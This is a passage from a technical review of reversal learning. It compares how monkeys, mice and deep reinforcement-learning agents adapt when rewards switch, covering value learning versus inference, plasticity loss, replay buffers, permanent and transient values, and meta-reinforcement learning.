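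In one dataset, two monkeys completed 15,500 trials at odds of 70/30, with one switch near the middle of each 80-trial block. A two-unit network predicted the monkeys' choices better than any of the standard models tested, including an ideal Bayesian observer. The ideal observer would have earned more reward than the monkeys, but it predicted their choices less accurately because they did not behave optimally.

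The one-unit network was the easiest to interpret, because its state came down to a single preference between options A and B:

L = log[P(choose A)/P(choose B)]

The researchers plotted how each outcome changed L. To a Bayesian observer of this task, a loss on A means the same as a win on B, so repeated losses on A would lead to a strong preference for B. For a value learner, losses on A only lower the value of A, so the preference fades to indifference. In the network fitted to one monkey, losses led to indifference. An unexpected reward also changed the preference a lot, as a large prediction error would. In both respects, the monkey was closer to value learning than to inference.

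No standard value-learning model matched it, though. In the two-unit network, an unrewarded choice moved the value of the chosen option towards that of the other option, instead of towards zero. When the researchers added this drift to a value-learning model, it predicted choices almost as well as the network. The drift can make a monkey indifferent between A and B, but only a reward from B can make it prefer B.

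Kim, Chow and Averbeck, in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, interpret the same dataset differently. They describe the monkeys as staying with one option until they detect the reversal and then switching abruptly, as a Bayesian observer would. Their graph of average choices shows an abrupt switch, but they fitted a model that assumes a single change of preference in each block, then aligned the blocks on the trial where the model placed that change. Aligning gradual, noisy changes in this way would also make the average look abrupt, so the graph is weak evidence that the monkeys inferred the reversal.

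Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The mice studied by Vertechi and colleagues came to behave as if they inferred which port was active, but in that task a single reward was enough to identify it. When the two options are rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, a single outcome is only weak evidence of which is better.

### Is one number per option enough?

Both value-learning models and simple inference models summarise the past in a few numbers. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested whether one value per option is enough to predict people's choices. They analysed 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial, people picked one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over the 150 trials of each task.

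The researchers started with the best conventional value-learning model they could find and replaced its parts with neural networks one at a time. They tested each version on data from people it had not been trained on. Guessing would correctly predict 25 per cent of choices.

| Model | What it can use to process a new reward | Choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best value-learning model | The chosen option's value, with a fixed update rule | 60.6 |
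| Flexible update | The chosen option's value, with a learned update rule | 60.8 |
| Flexible update with context | The values of all four options | 65.4 |
| Memory model | A separate memory of past rewards | 68.3 |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against conventional models. The model in that row could have learned any rule for combining an old value with a new reward, yet it learned almost the same rule as the conventional model and predicted choices no better. The form of the update was therefore not the problem, and predictions improved when the model could use more information about the past.

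In the memory model, the latest reward determines the chosen option's new value directly, without a prediction error. The memory controls how strongly the model responds to that reward, so the same number of points could produce very different values depending on earlier rewards. The effect of those earlier rewards took up to several dozen trials to fade.

The memory model also reproduced habits that the simpler models missed. People often tried all four options in four consecutive choices, about 5.4 times per person on average. The memory model did so 4.6 times and the flexible-update model 2.7 times.

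These results are evidence against storing only one value per option, but they are not evidence for context inference, because the payoffs drifted instead of switching and the main comparison did not include a model that inferred a hidden context. The results also do not conflict with the finding that two units were enough for the monkeys. Ji-An and colleagues needed small networks of 5 to 20 units to fit people's behavior in tasks with more options or more steps, and they attribute the increase to both the harder tasks and richer human thinking.

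### How neurons can represent a context

If an animal infers contexts, some of its neurons should carry information about the current one. An experimenter can test this with a decoder, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity used to distinguish one context from another. But a decoder can distinguish contexts even if the brain has no general code for context.

Suppose pictures of dogs earn a reward in context 1 and pictures of boats earn one in context 2, and that four groups of neurons each respond to one combination: a dog in context 1, a dog in context 2, a boat in context 1 and a boat in context 2. A decoder trained on all four combinations can identify the context perfectly. A decoder trained only on dogs would have weights of (1, −1, 0, 0), so it would output 0 for every boat and could only guess the context. If another group of neurons responded to the context regardless of the picture,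 a decoder trained on dogs would also work for boats.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained a decoder on neural recordings from monkeys in some of a task's conditions, then tested it on conditions left out of its training. They called a variable abstract if the decoder still worked. They found abstract codes in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. A summary of the work in the programme of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) also lists the anterior cingulate cortex and describes the task as serial reversal learning.

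A purely abstract code would not be enough to guide the choice. Let p be +1 for a dog and −1 for a boat, and let c be +1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2. A picture is rewarded when the product pc is +1, and no weighted sum of p and c can separate the rewarded combinations from the others. Neurons that respond to particular combinations make that separation easy. Bernardi and colleagues found that several variables had an abstract code, yet a decoder could still pick out many other groupings of the conditions. The arrangement of neural activity also changed with events in the task and with performance, which suggests a link to behaviour. But decoding shows only that the information is present, not that the monkey uses it to choose.

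Practice can make the brain's representation of context more general. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which colours showed monkeys the context, so they did not have to infer it from rewards. The colours were blue and green in one set of stimuli and pink and khaki in the other. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other (a correlation of −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

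Samborska and colleagues found a similar generality in mice. Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex responded in much the same way across reversal problems with different layouts, while activity in the hippocampus depended more on the details of each problem. This shared prefrontal code could help a mouse solve a new problem faster, although the recordings alone cannot show that it does.

### Activity that follows the chance of a reversal

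Kim and colleagues looked for a signal that builds up as evidence of a reversal accumulates. They used recordings of 573 to 1,023 prefrontal neurons at a time from the two monkeys in the 70/30 task, and found a pattern of activity that followed the probability of a reversal. Its strength on the next trial was roughly

x(next trial) = x(this trial) + shift

An unrewarded choice usually raised x, and a rewarded one lowered it. The pattern peaked on the trial when the monkey changed its preference.

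A standard theory is that a network holds such a running total by settling into one of a continuous line of stable states. The recordings fitted this theory at the start of each trial, when the activity was steady. Once the options appeared, the activity moved rapidly, but trials that started at different levels remained distinguishable. The researchers could use the activity at the start to predict the rest of the path with an average error of 13 per cent of its size.

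Recurrent networks trained on a similar task showed the same pattern of a steady period followed by movement. Pushing the networks' activity along this pattern changed their choices. The researchers did not do the equivalent experiment in monkeys.

The editors and reviewers at *eLife*, which published the study, called the findings "valuable" but the evidence "incomplete", citing problems with the networks' training and the analysis of their dynamics. Some of the resemblance came from the training. Kim and colleagues trained the 40 networks to copy a Bayesian observer, with a delay of a few trials before each change of choice, rather than to learn from reward, so the training itself taught them to switch abruptly. The steady period appeared only after the researchers also required the networks to keep their output at zero before choosing.

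The prefrontal signal also does not show whether monkeys infer contexts or learn values. If they infer contexts, their belief that the contingency has reversed should rise after losses and fall after wins. If they learn values, their incentive to change options should rise and fall in the same way.

### Learning between sessions, adapting within them

An animal might adapt to a switch in rewards by changing the connections between its neurons or by changing only their activity. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) distinguished between these possibilities in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes that carries signals about the value of choices.

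The mice licked left or right for water. On each trial, the better side had a 60 per cent chance of receiving a new reward and the other side had a 10 per cent chance. In another condition, the chances were 52.5 and 17.5 per cent. A reward stayed in place until the mouse collected it, and the odds changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over weeks of training, the mice came to rely more on recent rewards and to choose the better side more often.

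To test whether this improvement depended on changes in orbitofrontal connections, the researchers gave neurons there a protein that, when exposed to light, blocks an enzyme needed to strengthen connections. Connections that were already strong stayed strong. Five mice with the protein received three seconds of light after every choice for 30 sessions, and five control mice lacked the protein. The groups performed alike in the first five sessions, but after that the mice with blocked strengthening fell behind and learned more slowly to use recent rewards.

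By contrast, mice that had already mastered the task still adjusted their choices from trial to trial when the strengthening of orbitofrontal connections was blocked. Silencing the region's activity, however, impaired their choices. Trained mice therefore needed orbitofrontal activity to adapt within a session, but did not need to strengthen connections there.

Hattori and colleagues compared the mice with recurrent networks whose weights stayed fixed during each 500-trial session and changed only between sessions. Within a session, the networks could adapt only through their activity. Both the networks and the mice learned to favour the side that had recently given more reward. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate between the sides, which is useful because an uncollected reward stays in place.

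The experiment blocked only one way of strengthening connections in one brain region, so trained mice might still adapt within a session by changing connections elsewhere, or by a mechanism that does not depend on the blocked enzyme. Mice with the enzyme blocked still improved over the 30 sessions, but more slowly, so the orbitofrontal cortex is probably not the only place where mice learn how to handle reversals.

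## How well do deep reinforcement learning agents adapt by continuing to train?

In experiments by Hattori and colleagues, trained mice still adjusted to new odds when they could not strengthen connections in the orbitofrontal cortex. Most deep reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, can adapt to a switch only by training further, because a network without memory responds to the same picture in the same way until its weights change.

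In an early test, *Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) gave agents one point for each jelly bean they collected and took one away for each onion, then swapped the two items' values every 100,000 steps. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After every switch they effectively learned the task from scratch, and eventually they could learn neither task. Their networks had a memory, but it received only sight and scent, not the last reward, so it held no direct evidence of a switch.

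The switches do not fully explain the collapse, because the agents also collapsed in a separate run where jelly beans always gave a reward. In that run, they learned well for about a million steps, then stayed in areas they had already emptied or turned on the spot.

At least four things can slow an agent down after a switch. It has to unlearn its old values, it may be training on stored experience with outdated rewards, it may have stopped exploring, and its network may have lost plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. The average score doesn't distinguish between these causes, but some experiments isolate them.

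### Old values

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment in which outdated value estimates were almost the only possible cause of poor adaptation. An agent moved at random on a 5 × 5 grid with a possible reward in each corner, and only had to predict how much reward would follow from each square. Because it always moved at random, its exploration could not fade. In one version it kept its predictions in a table, so there was no network to lose plasticity. The corner rewards changed every 50 episodes, and ordinary temporal-difference learning made large errors after each change because its predictions still fitted the old rewards. Resetting every value to zero didn't solve the problem, because the agent then had to learn everything again.

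In a task with a single choice, an agent can unlearn an old value quickly. If a payoff changes from +1 to −1, an agent that starts from the old value has an error of 2, and one that starts from zero has an error of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, halving an error takes about seven updates, so the old value delays learning by only that much. Unlearning takes longer in tasks with many steps because the target for each state, r + γV(s′), includes the estimated value of the next state. If that estimate is out of date, the target is wrong too, so the correction has to spread back through the environment from the states where the rewards changed.

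Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, tried to speed up unlearning by changing the update itself. They adapted a proposed learning rule for neurons and multiplied the prediction error δ by π(a), the probability with which the agent chose the action:

V(a) ← V(a) + α π(a) δ

Suppose an agent picks dogs 90 per cent of the time and boats 5 per cent. A prediction error on a dog then changes its value 18 times as much as an equal error on a boat. The agent quickly abandons a frequent choice that stops being rewarded, but a chance reward for a rare choice has little effect.

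Chalmers and Luczak first used a seven-armed bandit in which the best arm became the worst every 100 steps. Ordinary Q-learning led at first, but the new learning rule overtook it. The ordinary agent needed a very high learning rate, usually between 0.7 and 1.5, to abandon a failed arm quickly, but this also made it settle on almost any arm that happened to give a reward.

Their second task drew on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A small network sorted points from several clusters into classes, and the researchers shuffled the class labels every 100 steps. With four classes, the network adapted better under the new learning rule than under the usual one. The clusters never changed, so the network had to learn new responses to the same groups rather than shift to another stimulus dimension. In both tasks, the new rule did worse than the usual one when there were many options, because the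 agent took too long to commit to a new option.

### Outdated rewards in the replay buffer

In a task where the reward switches from dogs to boats, an agent might have a replay buffer that holds the last 100,000 trials. If the agent picks each category as often after the switch as before, a network that fits the buffer perfectly will give dogs a value equal to the share of trials from before the switch, and boats a value equal to the share from after it. Boats will overtake dogs only after 50,000 new trials, however fast the network learns.

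One way to test this explanation is to change only the buffer. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) did so with DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment, including the rewards. The researchers lowered the reward at one goal and let the agent gather new experience only near that goal. With the old data still in the buffer, the agent's model kept overestimating the reward. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the change, the agent forgot the rewards everywhere else.

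The buffer in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) avoids both problems by dropping old samples only from the area where new ones are arriving. With about 25,600 stored samples, another model-based agent adapted to a similar change and settled close to the best possible performance. Ordinary buffers, which discard the oldest samples first, failed at every size tested from 25,600 to 1.8 million. With the two largest buffers, the agent did well for a while, but then its performance declined.

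A buffer can also slow learning just by growing. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, describe how the mix of data μ changes when the agent adds the data d from one more episode:

μ(k+1) = [k/(k+1)] μ(k) + [1/(k+1)] d(k+1)

By the thousandth episode, the latest episode makes up only a thousandth of the data in the replay buffer and of the gradient that updates the weights. Wu and colleagues count this as a mechanism of plasticity loss, although the network itself may still be fully able to learn. They propose sampling recent experience more often, with a weight that decreases linearly with age to a fixed minimum. This improved learning in standard robot simulations and video games, where rewards do not switch. Their derivation assumes that the buffer keeps all experience. In a buffer of fixed size, the newest data's share stops shrinking once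 the buffer is full.

### Too little exploration

An agent can't learn that boats are now rewarded without picking one, and many agents explore less as training goes on. With three categories, an agent that chooses at random on 20 per cent of trials will pick a boat by chance about once in 15 trials, compared with about once in 60 if it chooses at random on 5 per cent.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared eleven exploration methods on several hidden changes. In one task a yellow key opened a door for the first 5 million steps, and after that only a blue key did. NoisyNets, which explores by adding adjustable noise to the network's weights, did well on both measures of adaptation. One measure, the number of steps to recover, left out runs that never recovered, so a method that often failed could still score well on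 it.

Another of Balloch's tasks isolates exploration better. Lava that had carried a penalty and ended the episode became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. The old route still worked, so an agent that followed it got no prediction errors to learn from. In the picture task, the old choice is no longer rewarded, so the agent does get an error when the task changes. Only some of the methods led agents to find the shortcut.

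### Loss of plasticity

To measure plasticity directly, an experimenter can give the network something new to learn that has nothing to do with the task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, take the network at some point in training and add a random offset to each of its current outputs. They then train it briefly to produce these shifted outputs, and define its plasticity as

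P = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

The targets are set around the network's current predictions, so the starting loss is about the same at every stage of training, even if the network's values are badly outdated. The probe also involves no stored rewards and no exploration.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents to control three simulated bodies, with random noise added to their observations or actions. The rewards did not switch during training. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder bodies, and it helped more as observation noise increased. But in the hardest settings, the main cause of failure was unstable value learning, in which an agent trains on its own value predictions and those predictions diverge. A collapse in performance is therefore weak evidence of lost plasticity unless plasticity was also measured.

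Wu and colleagues also describe how the network itself can lose the ability to learn. They study the neural tangent kernel, a table of overlaps like K, but calculated from all of the network's weights instead of just the readout's. In a large, newly initialised network, this table almost certainly has no λ of zero, so the network can learn any list of answers. After long training, some λ can fall to zero. The network can then no longer correct the matching part of its error, just as a readout cannot separate boats from chairs once the representation has merged them.

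An experimenter can also compare how long an agent takes to recover after early and late reward switches. An agent that only has to unlearn the same old values should take about as long to recover from the thirtieth switch as from the third, but one whose network is losing plasticity should recover more slowly each time. Fading exploration would produce the same slowdown, so the experimenter has to hold exploration constant.

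### Mushrooms that change value

The coloured objects in *Forager* are mushrooms, and its longest switching experiment makes it possible to rule out some of these causes. The agent lives on a grid with two regions that grow identical-looking purple and orange mushrooms, and it can see only the 9 × 9 squares around it. The payoff depends on both the colour and the region, and alternates between two arrangements every 250,000 steps:

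| | Purple, upper region | Orange, upper region | Purple, lower region | Orange, lower region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second arrangement | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

The rewards in every column average −5. An agent that learned these long-run averages, as in the proof by Amiri and Magnússon, would avoid every mushroom and earn nothing. Perseverative errors also carry large penalties. After the first switch, one purple mushroom from the upper region loses the agent as much reward as three and a half used to earn.

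DQN and PPO were each tuned on only the first tenth of a 10-million-step run, which avoids the problem of lifetime tuning, and then run 30 times. Both fell well short of a search program that knew the position and current payoff of every mushroom. DQN did better than PPO, and its performance declined only slightly over the 40 blocks, while PPO's got much worse as the switches went on.

Outdated data can explain little of this, because DQN's buffer held only 1,000 steps, or 0.4 per cent of a block, and PPO discarded each batch of 2,048 steps after training on it. DQN also kept exploring throughout, since it moved at random on a fixed 10 per cent of steps. PPO has no fixed minimum rate of random moves, and training can make its choices less random.

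The researchers then added remedies for plasticity loss. They did not try the CReLU, ReDo or permanent-and-transient methods with PPO.

| Remedy | What it does | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | Pulls weights towards their starting values | Improved | Stopped the decline |
| L2 | Pulls weights towards zero | No clear gain | Largely stopped the decline |
| Shrink & Perturb | Periodically shrinks weights and adds noise | No clear gain | Largely stopped the decline |
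| CReLU | Uses units that cannot fall permanently silent | Improved | – |
| ReDo | Resets units that have gone quiet | Improved | – |
| Permanent and transient values | Learns slow and fast values separately | No clear gain | – |

DQN lost little plasticity, and the remedies that helped it did so mostly by making it adapt faster after each switch. L2 Init, which pulls the weights back towards their random starting values, helped PPO. This suggests that PPO's weights had drifted into a state from which the network learned poorly. The evidence is not conclusive, because L2 Init may also make the agent's choices more random and so restore exploration.

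None of the remedies brought either agent close to the search program. Memory did more. The simplest kind was a reward trace, a running average of recent rewards that the researchers added to the network's inputs:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1r

All the agents already received their last reward as an input, but most steps bring no reward, so evidence of a switch disappeared after a single step. In the trace, that evidence fades gradually. After a loss of 14 points, the network can therefore use the trace to treat the next purple mushroom differently, before any weight has changed. With the trace, DQN matched the search program at times and equalled the best remedy, ReDo. PPO also improved and declined more slowly.

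Recurrent networks, which learn what to remember, gave mixed results. A recurrent DQN beat the plain one but did worse than DQN with the simple trace. A recurrent PPO, called RTU-PPO, did best of all the learning agents, coming very close to the search program and showing no loss of plasticity. This may be because a network that can distinguish the two arrangements does not have to overwrite one set of values with the other at every switch. Greater exploration may also have contributed, since tuning gave RTU-PPO a bonus for random choices ten times as large as plain PPO's.

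### Freezing the weights

The researchers froze each agent's weights after 5 million steps, halfway through the run, to test whether the agents still depended on weight changes.

Every agent did worse once its weights were frozen. Plain DQN and PPO could then collect mushrooms effectively only in the region that gave rewards at the time of the freeze. The drop shows that the agents' scores had depended on continued weight changes, and that none of them had found a fixed set of weights that worked as well. It does not show that they relearned quickly, since an agent that took most of each block to recover would also do worse when frozen.

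When frozen, RTU-PPO and the agents with a reward trace did better than the other agents, so some of their adaptation came from memory. The researchers conclude from RTU-PPO's drop in performance when frozen that it was relearning its policy at every switch. But the drop could also occur if the agent used memory to change regions and training to make smaller corrections.

Memory helped less in a harder version of the task, where a species ran out once the agent had eaten 10,000 of its mushrooms and a new species with a new colour and payoff replaced it. All the PPO agents stopped improving early in the run and stayed below the search programs, and combining a trace with recurrence helped only modestly. Remembering old payoffs helps little with a species the agent has never met. But the world was also larger and the payoffs kept fluctuating, so the result can't be attributed to the new species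 alone.

### Permanent and transient values

Long-run averages are useless for choosing between dogs and boats, but they can be a good place to start after a switch. Anand and Precup built a method on this idea in 2023. The agent keeps a permanent value P, which changes slowly, and a transient value T, which changes quickly. It chooses by their sum:

Q(s, a) = P(s, a) + T(s, a)

Learning has three steps. After every action a, the agent computes the prediction error from the sum but changes only the transient weights w:

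δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

w ← w + αδ ∇T(s, a)

Here max takes the best next action a′, and ∇T is the direction in weight space that raises T fastest. Every k actions, the agent goes back over the states and actions it has recently stored, and moves the permanent weights θ towards the current sum at a lower learning rate, ᾱ:

θ ← θ + ᾱ[Q(s, a) − P(s, a)] ∇P(s, a)

Finally, it empties the store and shrinks the transient weights by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

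w ← λw

The store contains no rewards, so it can't feed outdated ones back into training. If the agent knows when a switch happens, it can run the last two steps at that moment and set λ to 0.

Suppose the reward of 1 alternates between dogs and boats, staying with each for equally long. Anand and Precup prove that, for values stored in a table and contexts drawn at random, the permanent value converges to the average over contexts, which here is 0.5 for each category. While dogs are rewarded, the transient value adds 0.5 for dogs and subtracts 0.5 for boats. If the agent clears the transient values at the switch, both categories return to 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, choosing a dog once without reward then lowers the value of dogs to 0.4 and puts boats ahead after a single error, whereas the ordinary agent in the earlier example made eight.

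Without a signal, the agent must rely on regular shrinking. With λ = 0.5, one round raises the value of boats from 0 to 0.25 even if the agent has not picked a boat, which partly makes up for a lack of exploration. Shrinking during a stable block reduces accuracy somewhat, so k and λ set the balance between speed and stability.

In Jelly Bean World, with rewards that flipped every 150,000 steps, this method collected more reward than ordinary DQN over 30 runs. DQN performed worse when given a large replay buffer. The method also beat a DQN that had a separate readout for each task and always knew which task it was in. Anand and Precup attribute this to the readouts sharing a representation that kept changing, so a task's readout no longer matched the representation when the task returned.

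The method did not clearly improve DQN's performance in *Forager*, possibly because the average reward there is −5 for every mushroom. An accurate permanent value would therefore discourage the agent from collecting any mushrooms, including those it could use to detect a switch. Tuning also selected the lowest available learning rate for the permanent part, which was a hundred-thousandth of the transient rate if the reported ratio compares the two. At that rate, the permanent part would have learned very little.

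### Separate representations

Anand and Precup (2026) point out in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that both parts of the 2023 version used the same features, so the permanent part could pick up details of the latest task that would soon be wrong. The new version gives each part its own representation.

In a small demonstration, the agent moved along a chain of seven states, with rewards of 1 at one end and 0.1 at the other that swapped every 50 episodes. The permanent part used the colour of each state, and the transient part used a single feature, light intensity, which was related to where the reward had first been. The agent readjusted within five episodes of each swap. The researchers had in effect given the agent the one weight that needed to change, so the demonstration shows how useful such a feature is, but not how an agent could find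 one.

For photographs, the permanent part is a neural network and the transient part is a set of tables. The agent looks up a transient value in four steps:

1. It converts the photograph to 64 shades of grey and treats it as a set of symbols, each giving a position and a shade.
2. It computes a short signature with MinHash, a method that makes similar sets likely to match. The probability that sets A and B match on one hash is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of their combined symbols that they have in common.
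3. Parts of the signature pick out one bin in each table. The photograph gets its own slot in the bin, and if the bin is full it replaces the photograph that has gone unused the longest. Its starting value is the average of the others in the bin.
4. In each table, the agent gives weight ρ to the photograph's own slot and shares the remaining 1 − ρ among its neighbours, then adds up the results from all the tables.

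The agent divides each prediction error among the slots in the same proportions, so it can make a large correction to its prediction for one photograph without disturbing its predictions for thousands of others. This is hard to do in a network with shared weights.

### The test with CIFAR-10 photographs

Anand and Precup tested the method on a task with five states and five actions. In each state, the agent received an image from particular categories of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images. The correct action earned a reward of +1 and usually moved the agent to the next state, while a wrong action earned a small penalty. Each run lasted 600,000 steps, and the correct action changed without a signal every 100,000 steps, for a total of five switches. They repeated the run with 30 random seeds.

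Here, a switch changes which response is rewarded, not which category. The agent sees one photograph and has to find the newly rewarded action, so it never chooses between a dog and a boat. A switch therefore cannot reveal that the agent's representation has merged two previously unrewarded categories, as a switch in the picture task can.

The main comparison was with PQN, a form of deep Q-learning that trains on fresh batches of experience and has no large replay buffer. The researchers also tried PQN with two well-known additions, and several other ways of combining fast and slow learning:

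| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Network plus slotted tables (the new method) | Recovered rapidly after switches |
| PQN | Learned slowly at first and recovered slowly |
| PQN with elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights | No different from PQN |
| PQN with continual backprop, which keeps resetting some units | No different from PQN |
| Two networks, as in the 2023 version | Did not learn a useful policy |
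| Slotted tables alone | Did not learn a useful policy |
| Network plus ordinary hashed tables | Poor, because unrelated photographs shared entries |
| Neural episodic control, which stores values under features learned by a network | Poor |

Elastic weight consolidation prevents forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ F(i) [θ(i) − θ_old(i)]²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, θ_old holds the earlier weights, and F(i) estimates how much weight i matters. After a switch, the agent needs to change its answers, and a penalty for moving away from the old weights does not speed that up. In this version the old weights were a moving average, updated every 32 steps. They trailed the current weights by only about 3,200 steps, so they could hardly have preserved a contingency from an earlier 100,000-step block.

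Continual backprop failed to help for a different reason. Each hidden unit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reset every 32 steps, so about a quarter of the units were reset at least once in each block. At best, such resets keep a network learning as well as it did when new, but PQN learned slowly even then.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Agents trained on one task for 250,000 steps and then had 50,000 steps to adapt to another. One comparison agent reinitialised its whole network at the switch, which removed both its old values and any loss of plasticity. It still adapted more slowly than the new method, even though it was given the time of the switch and the new method was not. Most of the delay must therefore have come from how slowly a network learns through small changes to shared weights. The new method also reached a good score about twice as fast as PQN in Craftax-Classic,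 a survival game whose reward rule does not switch, which suggests that part of its advantage is faster learning in general.

It is less clear whether the agent re-evaluated whole categories of photographs. In the chosen settings ρ was 1, so correcting one photograph's slot left its neighbours' slots unchanged. The smallest version of the task used 250 photographs per category. If each state drew on one category, the agent would have seen each photograph about 80 times per block, often enough to relearn many of them individually. The permanent network and the averages that new slots inherit could both spread learning between photographs. Testing the agent on new photographs from the same categories would show how much learning spread this way.

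In *Forager*, by contrast, three of the plasticity remedies did make DQN adapt faster. The two experiments tried different remedies, and the networks in *Forager* had far more opportunity to deteriorate, with 39 switches over 10 million steps compared with five over 600,000 in the photograph task. The 2023 version of permanent and transient values helped in neither experiment. *Forager* did not include the new version with tables, and the photograph test did not include a reward trace, the least demanding addition that worked in *Forager*.

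## How do agents learn to adapt faster from experience of many switches?

The researchers designed the memory in *Forager*, the reward trace, and chose its rate of decay in advance. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent develops its memory through training instead. It practises on many related tasks, such as runs of the picture task in which the reward moves at different times and to different categories, and learns how to adapt within a new run.

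### Slow weights and fast activity

The usual agent is a recurrent network. On each trial it receives the pictures, its own last action and the reward that the action brought. It combines these with h, the activity of its units, which carries over from the previous trial:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t))

Here x(t) is the new input, W and U are weights, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. A readout turns h(t) into a probability for each choice.

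During training, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts all the weights in small steps over thousands of episodes, or runs of the task. The researchers then freeze the weights. After that, only the network's activity, h, can change, so any adaptation to a switch has to come from h.

Reward alone can train a network to adapt in this way. Over many episodes, choosing dogs is rewarded no more often than choosing boats or chairs, so weights that simply favour dogs earn a reward on a third of trials. To do better, the network has to base its choices on its recent actions and rewards. Training also counts the rewards of later trials, so it favours weights that keep useful information in h until the network needs it. *Learning to reinforcement learn* reports that the network performed at chance when the last reward was removed from its inputs.

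### One switch with the weights fixed

Suppose training has gone as well as possible, and three units encode the probabilities that the Bayesian filter computes for a hazard rate of 2 per cent. A real network would probably spread this information over many units. The reward has been on dogs for a long time, and then it moves to boats.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Dog unit afterwards | Boat unit afterwards | Chair unit afterwards |
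|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the switch | Dog | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First after it | Dog | 0 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Second | Chair | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Third | Boat | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

After the first failure, the inputs "picked a dog" and "no reward" together switch off the dog unit and raise the other two. The network needs both inputs because a missing reward rules out only the category just picked. It then happens to pick a chair, which is also wrong. The dog unit is still low from the previous trial, so the second failure leaves only boats. The network makes two errors, compared with eight for the value learner in the first example, and the same weights will handle the next switch.

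### The experiments of 2016

The first bandit experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* had two arms, and the researchers drew new payoffs for each 100-trial episode. After 20,000 training episodes, the network with frozen weights lost less reward than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible method for this problem. These results are averages for the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, selected on separate episodes. The experiment measured fast learning from a fresh start rather than recovery from a switch, because the payoffs stayed constant within an episode and the researchers cleared the network's activity before each one.

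In another experiment, the reward probabilities changed during an episode. The two arms gave rewards with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p jumped without a signal, often in some episodes and rarely in others. Only the rewards indicated which kind of episode the network was in. The network lost less reward than UCB, Thompson sampling and the simple value update with its best fixed learning rate, 0.5.

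When the researchers fitted the value update to the network's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in episodes where the payoffs jumped often. People show the same pattern in volatile periods. The network's response to an outcome therefore depended on how often the payoffs had been changing, even though its weights stayed fixed. The fit does not prove that the network has a learning rate, just as it does not prove this for people.

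The third experiment used Harlow's design. Each episode showed the same two photographs up to ten times, in random positions. Choosing one always gave a reward of +1, and choosing the other gave −1. The network chose a photograph by turning its simulated gaze to it. The researchers tested it on 1,000 photographs they had kept out of training. The first choice in an episode could only be a guess, but from the second trial on, a successfully trained network always chose the rewarded photograph, even if its first guess had been wrong. Training was unreliable, though. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs reached the highest possible score with the better architecture, and 26 per cent with a simpler one.

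According to *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, the same group later applied the idea to the brain, suggesting that the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus together build up the working memory that makes fast adaptation possible. Hattori and colleagues' results in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex fit this general scheme.

### A learning rule that a brain could use

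There is a difficulty with the analogy. The standard way to train a recurrent network works backwards through a record of its earlier activity, and a synapse in the brain has no such record. RECOLLECT, a learning rule introduced in 2024, uses only signals that a synapse could have at the time:

- A trace at each connection records how much its past input still affects a memory unit.
- When the network chooses an action, feedback from that action combines with the trace to form a tag, which marks the connections that contributed to the choice.
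- The prediction error δ reaches every connection, and each weight changes by βδ times its tag, where β is the learning rate.

The network's memory also has a simple form. Each memory unit M mixes its old activity with a candidate for new activity, C:

M(t) = k M(t−1) + (1 − k) C(t)

The unit keeps its stored value when the gate k is close to 1, and new evidence overwrites that value as k falls. The network learns when to raise and lower k.

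In the reversal task, one lever gave a reward on 75 per cent of pulls and the other on 25 per cent. Each episode lasted 100 pulls. The networks' memory carried over between episodes, so an episode could begin with a real switch in which lever was better. The networks had four or five memory units. They trained for 20,000 episodes, or 2 million pulls, and then completed 300 more episodes with learning and exploration turned off.

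| What happened between episodes | Signal at the end of an episode | Median correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The levers always swapped | Yes | 99.7 |
| The levers always swapped | No | 87.8 |
| The better lever was redrawn at random | Yes | 94.9 |

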